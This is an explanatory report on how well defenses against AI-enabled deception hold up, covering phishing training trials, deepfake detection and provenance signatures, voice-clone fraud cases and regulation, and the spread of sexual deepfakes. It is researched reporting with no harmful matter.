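*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The medical center randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page when they clicked. Depending on the group, the page was either text or an interactive exercise, and either general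 or about the email they had just fallen for. The control group saw only an error message.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

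The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

The result was weak partly because few people studied the lesson. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted under ten seconds, and people completed the lesson in only 24% of visits. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were sent one but didn't finish it. They may already have been more conscientious, although people who finished the reading pages showed no such advantage.

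In the trial, telling people about their mistake and explaining it added very little. The control group received the same fake attacks, so this result doesn't show that exposure is useless. The error message may have made some of the control group suspicious, which would hide part of the training's benefit. Clicking is only the first step of most attacks, so training might still stop some people from typing in a password.

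### Replies and better results

The companies that sell this training disagreed in different ways. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course, wrote in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* that click rates among its customers fall from more than 30% to under 5% when they train and test staff at least monthly. He acknowledged his bias but gave no comparison with untrained staff. Without one, the drop can't be credited to training, because a company could get the same improvement by switching from the vacation email to the easier-to-spot password email.

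Proofpoint's *Training Efficacy* mostly accepted the findings, even though the trial had used Proofpoint's platform. It argued for interactive lessons within a day of the mistake, rather than at the moment of embarrassment. That may well work better, but the trial didn't test it.

The most encouraging study is *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated attack had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, and about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again.

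Mandatory lessons could explain the difference from San Diego, where people could close the page. But this study had no untrained group either, and the share of recipients fooled ranged from zero to 36% depending on the email. The 70% is also weak evidence for the training, because 64.5% of all employees never failed during the year, and many of those who failed once would have avoided failing again even without training.

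Other large studies found little benefit or none. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting among 12,511 people at a financial technology firm. Click rates were again higher for harder emails, at 15% against 7% for easy ones. In an earlier trial with 14,000 employees, published by Daniele Lain and colleagues in 2022, the training page made people somewhat more likely to fail.

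*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) may help explain that. The researchers studied the records of 19,341 university employees across 17 simulated attacks. People who clicked on one fake were about twice as likely as others to click on the next, mostly because some people are consistently more likely to click. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people, much as a near miss can.

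The effect depended on the page's design, however. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious mail largely removed the effect, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. Teaching people a list of signs is much like writing the rules for Graham's first filter by hand, and an attacker can get around both by leaving out the signs.

### Who learns from an attack

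In a typical month in San Diego, about 10% of the staff clicked on a fake phishing email and were given a lesson. About a quarter of the lessons were finished, so only two or three employees in every hundred completed one that month. The other 90% or so got no lesson because they had avoided the fake email, but that didn't prove they were safe, since hundreds of people avoided seven fakes in a row and then clicked on the eighth.

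The same trial accidentally tested a filter. The medical center had meant to set Microsoft's email software to let the simulated attacks through, but in two of the months it got the setting wrong for part of the control group, and the software quarantined nearly all of the simulated emails sent to those employees. The emails came from a commercial library of templates, so they may have been easy to detect. Even so, the filter protected those employees far more than a 1.7-point improvement would have. Ho and colleagues also advise organizations to spend money on technical measures, such as password managers that won't fill in a password on the wrong website.

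Crude email attacks built defenses, but mainly in software. Providers update the filter with each reported message and can apply the update to millions of inboxes at once. A person learns mostly from the attacks in their own inbox, and usually closes the training page before learning much from it.

Filters still depend on people to recognize and report attacks. In Graham's design, any message the user doesn't delete as spam counts as legitimate, so a phishing email that fools its reader makes the next one slightly harder to block. But not everyone has to spot the attack. In 36% to 55% of the campaigns that Rozema and Davis studied, reports came in before anyone had clicked. One alert employee can give the security team time to remove the message from everyone else's inbox, including those of colleagues who haven't learned from earlier attacks.

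## Spotting deepfakes: whether old signs and detectors still work

Training that lists the warning signs in a phishing email stops helping once attackers leave those signs out. The same has happened with deepfakes. The best-documented case is a test that relied on early fake faces not blinking.

### The blinking test

A free program for swapping faces in videos appeared in early 2018. By June, *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) had described a way to detect its output by looking for a lack of blinking. An adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, so a photograph taken at a random moment would catch a blink about 7.5% of the time. But people rarely post photos of themselves with their eyes shut. The program learned from posted photos, so it had hardly any closed eyes to copy.

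To run the test, software found the face in each frame, adjusted it to a standard size and angle, and cut out the eyes. A neural network then estimated whether each eye was open or closed, using the preceding frames to settle doubtful cases. A face that went too long without blinking was probably fake. The network scored 0.99 at telling open eyes from closed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That score doesn't measure how well the test told fake videos from real ones.

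People blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading. If blinks came at random, a 30-second clip of someone at rest would have no blinks about 1 time in 5,000, but a clip of someone reading would have none about 1 time in 10. So a blink test could wrongly flag a real video of a politician reading from a teleprompter.

The bigger problem was that forgers could make deepfakes blink. In *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye*, Lyu reported a detection rate of over 95% but predicted that forgers would add blinking by training their models on images of closed eyes or on video. Gregory writes in *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies* that within weeks of publication, Lyu received deepfakes that blinked. By then CBS News, New Scientist and others had covered the test, and many people thought they had a robust way to spot a fake.

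A year later, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had adapted. His group had moved on to other flaws, such as a nose pointing in a slightly different direction from the head. In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) told Congress that attackers seemed to have the upper hand because they could adjust their software whenever someone published a detection method.

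Keeping the methods secret might not have helped much. Some later detectors looked for the faint, invisible changes in skin color that come with each heartbeat. A study reported by BBC Science Focus found that deepfakes now show these changes too. Forgers usually start from real footage of a person, and the pulse can carry over into the fake without anyone trying to fool a detector.

The crude fakes of 2018 did prompt a defense, and within months. It was also obsolete within months.

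### Old signs in current advice

Official guidance still includes many of the old signs. In December 2024 the FBI (2024) told people to look for distorted hands or feet and unrealistic teeth or eyes. It kept the advice about hands and shadows in May 2025 and repeated it in July 2026, though it added that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. The American Bankers Association Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet produced with the FBI, tells readers to check whether the person blinks too much or too little, seven years after forgers beat that test. Jackson State University's handout *Deepfake Videos and Audio* (2025) lists blinking, a flat or robotic voice, and too many or too few fingers as signs.

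Some of this advice is still useful, because a hand with six fingers is still good evidence of a fake. The trouble comes when people find nothing wrong. Suppose that half the videos someone checks are fake, and that 5% of real videos seem to have a flaw because of blur or bad lighting. The chance that a video is fake then depends on how many fakes still have visible flaws:

| Fakes with a visible flaw | Chance of a fake if the viewer sees a flaw | Chance of a fake if the viewer sees none |
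|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 40% | 89% | 39% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |

Suppose a video has a 50% chance of being fake before a viewer inspects it. If most fakes have visible flaws, a video that passes inspection is probably real. Once few fakes have them, passing leaves the chance of a fake close to 50%. Viewers who learned the signs when most fakes were bad may still feel reassured when a video passes.

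The FBI and the bankers also recommend agreeing on a secret word with family members, and the bankers advise checking requests through trusted phone numbers. These checks don't depend on how good the fake is. But a reader who first checks the hands and shadows and finds them normal may not bother to call.

### How well people do

On average, people are barely better than chance at spotting deepfakes. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that they were right 55.5% of the time, with a margin of error that included 50%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of still faces in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* and found 56.1% accuracy, which they judged to be above chance. The two results are much the same for someone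 deciding whether to trust a face on a screen.

These averages cover deepfakes of very different quality. *Is this real?*, a comparison of people and machines, cites video studies in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. In an earlier experiment described in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?*, people caught 71% of the lower-quality deepfakes but only 24% of the high-quality ones. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of where people look, also found that detection gets harder as visible flaws disappear. Skill at spotting bad fakes apparently does not carry over well to good ones.

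Skill at spotting fake faces may not carry over to voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, had 172 young adults judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them artificial. They got 65% of the faces right but only 54% of the voices, and how well they did on one task barely predicted how well they did on the other. They were about equally confident in both, at 3.7 for faces and 3.8 for voices on a five-point scale. Higher confidence went with somewhat better accuracy on faces but slightly worse accuracy on voices.

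Participants who said they relied more on inflection were more likely to judge a voice real, but no more likely to be correct. Listening for inflection would have made sense when fake voices sounded robotic. Those who paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, but this advantage may not last. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026) reports that a voice clone made from a few seconds of audio now includes pauses and breathing noise.

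Training helps somewhat. In the 56-paper analysis, accuracy rose to about 65% when researchers gave people feedback, AI assistance or exaggerated versions of the fakes. Stockner and colleagues found 62% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection. Some larger reported gains are less convincing. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* cites an experiment in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, but the test had 25 fake videos and only 4 real ones, so a person who called everything fake would have got 86% right.

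### Overconfidence as a measure of complacency

Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, tested whether people know how poorly they detect deepfakes. They told 210 people that each video had a 50% chance of being a deepfake, then showed them 16 clips of about ten seconds each. One group first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do. Another could win £3 if a randomly chosen answer was right. Neither group did better than the rest. Participants mistook fakes for real videos more often than the reverse and overestimated their own ability.

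The test was hard because the clips came from a collection that AI detectors had often misjudged. On a broader sample of 166 videos from the same source, people did significantly better than chance. But they probably do worse outside the laboratory, where nobody warns them that half of what they are about to see is fake.

Overconfidence is usually easier to measure than complacency. Researchers can subtract a person's accuracy from their stated confidence, but to measure complacency they have to decide how much preparation the evidence warrants. Suppose a clerk is 80% sure of each judgment but right only 55% of the time, a gap of 25 points. If the clerk's rule is to phone and check a request only when less than 75% sure, they will never check. They would check every request if their confidence matched their accuracy.

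This gap counts as complacency only if earlier bad fakes helped cause it. People overrate themselves at many things, and nobody has shown that crude deepfakes caused this gap. Researchers could test this by showing obvious fakes to one group and none to another, then testing both on convincing ones. If the first group were more confident but no more accurate, and less likely to call to verify what they saw, the crude fakes would have done harm.

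Not everyone is overconfident, either. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, people judged AI-generated landscapes, buildings and interiors. They got 63.7% right, and their confidence was lower than their accuracy for all but one image generator. The researchers saw this as a sign of growing caution. People may be learning not to trust their eyes, which would help them more than a list of flaws to look for.

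### Why detectors fail on new fakes

Developers train a detector on thousands of recordings labeled real or fake, adjusting its internal settings so that its scores better match the labels. The detector learns the flaws of the fakes in its training set, much as people learned to check images for the wrong number of fingers. It may learn to recognize the faint seam where an older program pasted a face onto a head, but a newer generator that creates the whole scene at once leaves no such seam.

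Researchers usually measure detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly from social media. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Then they retrained the freely available detectors on 60% of this material and tested them on the rest.

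| Detector | Material | AUC on older tests | AUC on 2024 material | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for video work out to a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing scores 0.5. A detector whose AUC falls by 50%, from 1 to 0.5, does no better than guessing.

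Newer generators caused part of the problem. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from generators such as OpenAI's Sora, and retraining cut the gap to about 5%. Retrained detectors still did badly when a forger had altered something other than a face, or only one of several faces in the picture. Background music, which a forger can add without any skill, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18%.

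Commercial detectors did better. The best correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers couldn't trace a clip to its source, they labeled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had also flagged it. After retraining, the best free detectors came within about 3 percentage points on video and audio, which suggests that the companies' main advantage is having recent fakes to train on.

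A platform would have trouble using the best video detector automatically. It caught about 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the real videos. If 1 in 100 uploads is fake, a million uploads would produce about 7,700 correct alarms and 200,000 false ones. The detector might do better on ordinary uploads, which are probably easier to judge than videos that somebody already found suspicious. The best image detector missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake.

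Detectors have done no better in newer tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes several. In one, leading detectors did little better than guessing on images chosen because they had fooled people. In another, simple changes to image quality defeated most of the free detectors. The paper proposes a detector that its developers keep updating.

Spam filters keep up through retraining, but deepfake detectors are harder to retrain. Millions of people label spam every day by deleting it. To label deepfakes, Chandra and colleagues needed a team of seven to search for original recordings, consult fact-checkers and compare findings, and still had to discard the cases they couldn't settle. As with phishing emails, people don't report the fakes that fool them, so the best ones rarely get into the next training set.

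### Signed records and watermarks

Defenses that rely on a flaw in the fake stop working when forgers fix the flaw, but those that rely on where a recording came from, or on the procedure for acting on it, can last because better fakes don't affect them. Lyu has moved away from his own blinking test for this reason. He wrote in January 2026 that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate" and recommended signed records of origin alongside forensic tools.

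The main standard for such records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a short code from the image data and uses a secret key to sign it, along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the image afterward, the code no longer matches the image. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry listing the changes.

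Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon have all built the standard into some cameras, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photos since 2025. OpenAI attaches records to the images and videos its models make. Platforms have been the weakest part of this system, because they often strip out the records when people upload files. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its record intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. California passed a law that year requiring large platforms to show such records from January 2027.

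A signature can also be wrong. In September 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to make it sign an image it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. The failure was serious, but Nikon could undo it, whereas nobody could make blinking a reliable test again once deepfakes began to blink. Even a working signature proves only which device or program handled the file, so a person can still get a valid signature on a staged scene or a photo of a screen.

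Watermarks label AI-generated content rather than real recordings. When one of Google's models generates an image, a tool called SynthID slightly alters the pixels. People can't see the change, but a detector Google trained can find it, often even after cropping or compression. By November 2025 Google had watermarked more than 20 billion pieces of content, and people could check an image for the watermark in the Gemini app.

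Watermarking works only for generators whose makers take part. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model can often remove the watermark by deleting a line of code. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that strips many kinds of watermark from finished images without information about how the watermark works. A forger could also run a genuine photograph through Google's image editor, make a trivial change, and present the resulting watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake, which would help a politician who wants to deny something real.

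A missing watermark therefore shows very little, and so does a missing signature, since most genuine photos still don't have one. Signatures are most useful where people can insist on them. A news agency can refuse unsigned pictures from its own photographers, but a voter scrolling through a feed can't demand signatures. Labels based on these systems may not be enough to protect that voter either. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes experiments in which a fake video bearing on a man's guilt kept influencing viewers even after a warning.

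Checking through a second channel, such as calling back on a known number, needs no new technology and works just as well against a perfect fake. It fails if people skip it, or if the criminal has taken over the phone they call.

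## Voice-clone fraud: what banks, regulators and families changed

In March 2019, the head of a British energy company got a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid without calling back.

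Several officials told the Journal they knew of no earlier cybercrime that had clearly used AI. The fake voice was already good enough to fool a man who knew the real one, but reports of such thefts stayed rare for years. Voice cloning is therefore a useful test of whether institutions act while losses are still small.

### The cases and their cost

The thieves called the British executive twice more that day. They first claimed that the parent company had sent a refund, then asked for a second payment. He refused because the refund hadn't arrived and the last call came from an Austrian number. The Verge reported that he phoned his real boss and was dealing with the real man and the fake one at the same time. The Washington Post's *In AI first, voice-mimicking software used in a major heist* quotes an email in which he called the first request "rather strange". He had felt he had to comply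 because the voice was so lifelike.

The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole loss. Most of the evidence that the thieves used AI comes from the insurer, whose fraud expert cloned his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real. Investigators had not identified any suspects, so the thieves may have used a skilled human mimic instead.

In 2023, many of the targets were families. That March, the Washington Post reported on a Canadian couple in their seventies who believed their grandson was in jail and needed bail. They withdrew 3,000 Canadian dollars and went to a second branch for more. The manager there told them another customer had received a similar call with a faked voice. Another couple in the report lost about $15,000 and had no way to get it back. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned the public about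 such calls the same month.

These voices convinced parents and grandparents, but hardly anyone could check whether the voices were cloned. Callers were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before AI, and bad phone lines and listeners' fear helped them do it.

Arup, the engineering firm, lost far more in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the CFO in Britain. He was suspicious, but a video call with what looked like the CFO and several colleagues reassured him. He sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported. He discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the fake participants in advance from existing footage. If so, the fake participants couldn't have answered an unexpected question.

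Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. The attempt took about 45 minutes and the result wasn't very convincing, he said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). He advised companies to monitor their systems for unusual activity, rehearse their response and talk openly about attacks. He mentioned no new rule for approving payments.

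In May 2025, the FBI warned that someone was impersonating senior US officials in text and voice messages, and in December it said the impersonations were continuing. In the best-known case, someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A US official told the Associated Press that these attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The State Department alerted its diplomats. The impersonators mainly wanted access to accounts and information, so there is no dollar figure for the damage.

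A cloned voice fooled a company director six years before a crude campaign against cabinet members, so the known fakes did not improve steadily. Someone who had heard only about the Rubio messages could easily have underestimated what a cloned voice could do.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got an automated call in a good imitation of President Biden's voice. The call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged them to save their votes for November. Biden won anyway as a write-in candidate, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

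Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organizing the calls and said he had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. He testified that he had meant the calls to warn people about the dangers of AI, and described them as his "one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, announced that a 1991 robocall law covers AI voices. The law prohibits most calls to homes that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that a cloned voice is artificial. Callers who use one need consent and must identify themselves, and state attorneys general can sue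 those who don't.

The robocall probably influenced this ruling less than the timing suggests. The FCC had opened its inquiry in November 2023, saying that voice cloning appeared to fall under the law. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to confirm this five days before the call went out. But the ruling cites the robocall and the distress calls of 2023 as examples of harm, so early incidents at least strengthened the case for it.

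The ruling is most useful against businesses and campaigns that want to stay within the law, because criminals trying to steal from people will not ask for their consent first.

The FCC could have pursued both penalties in the New Hampshire case even if Kramer had hired a human impressionist instead of using a cloned voice. The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine against him for spoofing, which means making a call appear to come from someone else's number. It imposed the fine that September, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what regulators had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. That case concerned the company's failure to verify the caller's number properly.

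The state did worse in court. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. Later that year, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from repeating his conduct anywhere in the country. The phone company had agreed to pay, but Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

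### The FTC's contest

In November 2023, the FTC announced a contest for ways to protect people from voice cloning. Entrants could propose a way to stop unauthorized cloning, detect a clone during a call, or check a recording afterward. The judges, who included Arvind Narayanan, based half of each score on how well the idea worked and how easily people could put it into use, according to the FTC's *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024).

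The FTC split $35,000 among three winning entries. One used AI to detect differences between real and synthetic speech. Another slightly altered voice recordings before people posted them online, so that cloning software would produce a poor copy. The third was a microphone that could certify that a living person had spoken into it.

The first approach, like other detectors, has to keep up with new cloning software. The second can't protect recordings that are already public. The third works only if people buy the new microphones and phone networks pass on the certificate. The FTC had no power to make phone makers or networks adopt any of them, so the contest mainly produced ideas rather than defenses.

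An FTC rule that took effect in April 2024 bans the impersonation of businesses and government agencies. As adopted, it did not cover someone posing as a grandchild, though the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals.

### Banks that kept voice login

Some banks let customers log in to telephone banking with their voice. Software compares the caller's speech with a stored voiceprint, a record of traits such as pitch and pace. HSBC UK (2021) reported that its system had 2.8 million active users and had prevented almost £249 million in attempted fraud in a year. Voice login made sense at the time because criminals could buy stolen passwords far more easily than they could clone a voice.

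In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a cloned voice. He had uploaded five minutes of speech to a free service and adjusted the result until it worked, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. In November 2024, 21 months later, a BBC reporter was still able to use a clone of her own voice to get past the checks at Santander and at Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds.

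The banks may still have judged the risk correctly. Both journalists knew their own personal details, which a thief would have to steal, and there is little public evidence that criminals have taken much money this way. Banks also normally have to refund a customer when a thief gets into the account, so they mostly risked their own money by keeping voice login.

What HSBC told its customers is harder to defend. In May 2026, HSBC still said on its UK website that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", and it made the same claim in July on its website for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. The claim was already doubtful in 2017, when a BBC reporter's twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating him. Customers who believe it have less reason to be careful. Repeating it in 2026 suggests complacency, even if the bank's security staff know better.

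These pages may be out of date, so they don't prove that HSBC customers could still log in by voice in 2026. Banks seldom announce which checks they have dropped, and it is unclear how many still rely on voice. In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still did, and that this terrified him.

### Call-back rules, check questions and code words

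Under a call-back rule, employees must confirm a payment request by calling a number already on file. Many companies adopted these rules because of forged emails, before voice clones were common.

A check question can also expose a fake. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received messages and then a call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller had Vigna's southern Italian accent and wanted help with a confidential deal. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

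The question worked because the fraudsters had copied Vigna's voice but didn't know what he had said in private. But the executive had to be suspicious enough to ask it. The employees at the energy company and at Arup had doubts too, but the fakes reassured them. A call-back rule protects even an employee who suspects nothing. Suppose 100 employees get a convincing call and 30 become suspicious. If all 30 ask a good question, they stop 30 frauds, whereas 80 would be stopped if 80 of the 100 employees followed a call-back rule.

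The call-back rule fails if a boss can waive it for an urgent or secret payment, because fraudsters nearly always say the payment is urgent or secret. There is no good estimate of how often call-backs stop voice-clone fraud, since companies have little reason to publicize an attempt that cost them nothing.

The usual advice to families is to agree on a code word. PaymentsJournal had already suggested code words for colleagues in its commentary on the 2019 theft. There are few good figures on how many families have a code word. Starling Bank surveyed about 3,000 British adults in 2024 for a campaign promoting code words, and 46% didn't know that voice-clone scams existed, so few of them can have agreed on a code word to stop one.

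In the same survey, 28% of respondents said a voice-clone scam had targeted them in the past year. People can barely tell a cloned voice from a real one, so many of these respondents may have been guessing.

A frightened relative may also forget a code word, and a scammer can pretend to have forgotten it. Calling back requires no preparation. In one of the 2023 cases the FCC cited, an Arizona mother heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing while a man demanded a ransom. People with her reached the real daughter within minutes, and she paid nothing.

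### What the FBI counted

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These were 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. AI's share varied with the type of fraud:

| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
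| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier) | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Distress calls are part of the confidence category. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them, or about 0.6% of all reported AI-related losses. The FBI's wording doesn't make clear whether all of these calls involved AI.

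Distress calls, the best-known form of the crime, thus account for a tiny part of the recorded loss. A call lasts minutes, and the caller can take only what the family can raise that day. An investment fraudster can work on a victim for months, showing fake profits to encourage larger payments. The average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000. Families can also quickly expose a fake distress call, while someone with a fake trading account may suspect nothing until they try to withdraw money.

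Many people who lose money to distress calls never report it, sometimes out of shame. Others report the theft but don't realize that software made the voice. But even if actual losses were 20 times the recorded amount, they would total about $100 million, less than a sixth of the AI-related investment losses that victims reported.

SecureWorld (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is probably right, but the figure may also include fraud committed without AI, because the FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions AI at all. The FTC has sued companies for falsely promising investment profits from AI. A victim of such a scheme would likely mention AI in a complaint, even if the trading software never existed. The FBI doesn't show how much of the $632 million comes from complaints like this.

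The low share for business email compromise could mean that victims don't notice the AI, that call-back rules stop most cloned voices, or that criminals do well enough with ordinary email. If the last explanation is right, companies that stayed fairly calm have been justified so far, but losses could rise once cloning becomes the easier way to steal. The FBI did not count AI-related fraud before 2025, so its figures can't show how fast those losses have grown.

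### Who acted and who paid

US agencies responded at very different speeds after the energy company's loss became public in August 2019:

| Response | Date | Time since August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC workshop on voice cloning | January 2020 | 5 months |
| FTC warning about fake family emergencies | March 2023 | about 3½ years |
| FCC inquiry and FTC contest | November 2023 | over 4 years |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | about 4½ years |
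| FBI's first separate count of AI-related fraud | April 2026 | over 6½ years |
| First roundtable of the federal Payment Fraud and Scams Working Group | July 2026 | nearly 7 years |

The FTC held its workshop when only a few thefts were known, and the FCC also acted while recorded losses were small. But these early measures were mostly discussion and advice, which cost little and left people to deal with scam calls on their own. Measures that could have put more of the burden on companies came later or stalled. The Associated Press reported that the FCC was developing further AI rules in 2024 but has since shown signs of loosening regulation. The working group described in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) was still discussing with technology and telephone companies how the government could detect and prevent fraud.

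An insurer paid for the 2019 theft, but families usually had to bear their own losses. US banks generally have to refund money that a thief takes from an account, but not money that a customer was tricked into sending. Banks therefore have a stronger financial reason to stop a thief who uses a cloned voice to get into an account than one who uses it to persuade the customer to send money. People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints in the FBI's count but reported 39% of the losses.

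Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most individuals who are tricked into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Regulators introduced the rule because this kind of fraud was already costing people hundreds of millions of pounds a year, mostly through older scams that did not use cloned voices. The rule also gives families some protection against voice clones.

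## Sexual deepfakes: the wait for a law

When a thief uses a cloned voice to empty an account, a bank or insurer sometimes shares the loss, which gives it a reason to prevent the next theft. But hardly any company loses money when somebody puts a woman's face on a pornographic video. A crude fake can humiliate her even if it fools no one, so these videos were already harmful when the first ones appeared in 2017. Publishing them did not become a federal crime in the United States until May 2025.

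### From Reddit to Taylor Swift

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of Gal Gadot and other actresses swapped in. Samantha Cole, who broke the story for the technology site Motherboard, thought the Gadot video was believable at a glance but would not fool anyone who looked closely, because the face sometimes slipped. Within two months, people could make such videos with a free program, and the Reddit forum about them soon had about 90,000 subscribers.

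Websites reacted quickly, at least in their stated policies. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, and Twitter and Pornhub announced bans. A new site called MrDeepfakes replaced the forum as the main meeting place.

The DeepNude app of June 2019 let users with no skill turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Cole found the results convincing for some sharp photos and badly wrong for others. The programmer withdrew the app within days, saying the world was not ready for it, but copies kept circulating. That September, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as nine months earlier. It classed 96% of them as nonconsensual pornography, while experts at the time were mostly warning about deepfakes' effect on elections.

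*Fake Images and Real Victims* (Beck) dates the first widely reported cases in American schools to October 2023. One victim, Elliston Berry of Texas, was 14 when a classmate made explicit images of her. By then anyone could download a model built to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found nearly 35,000 such models, 96% of which depicted women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022.

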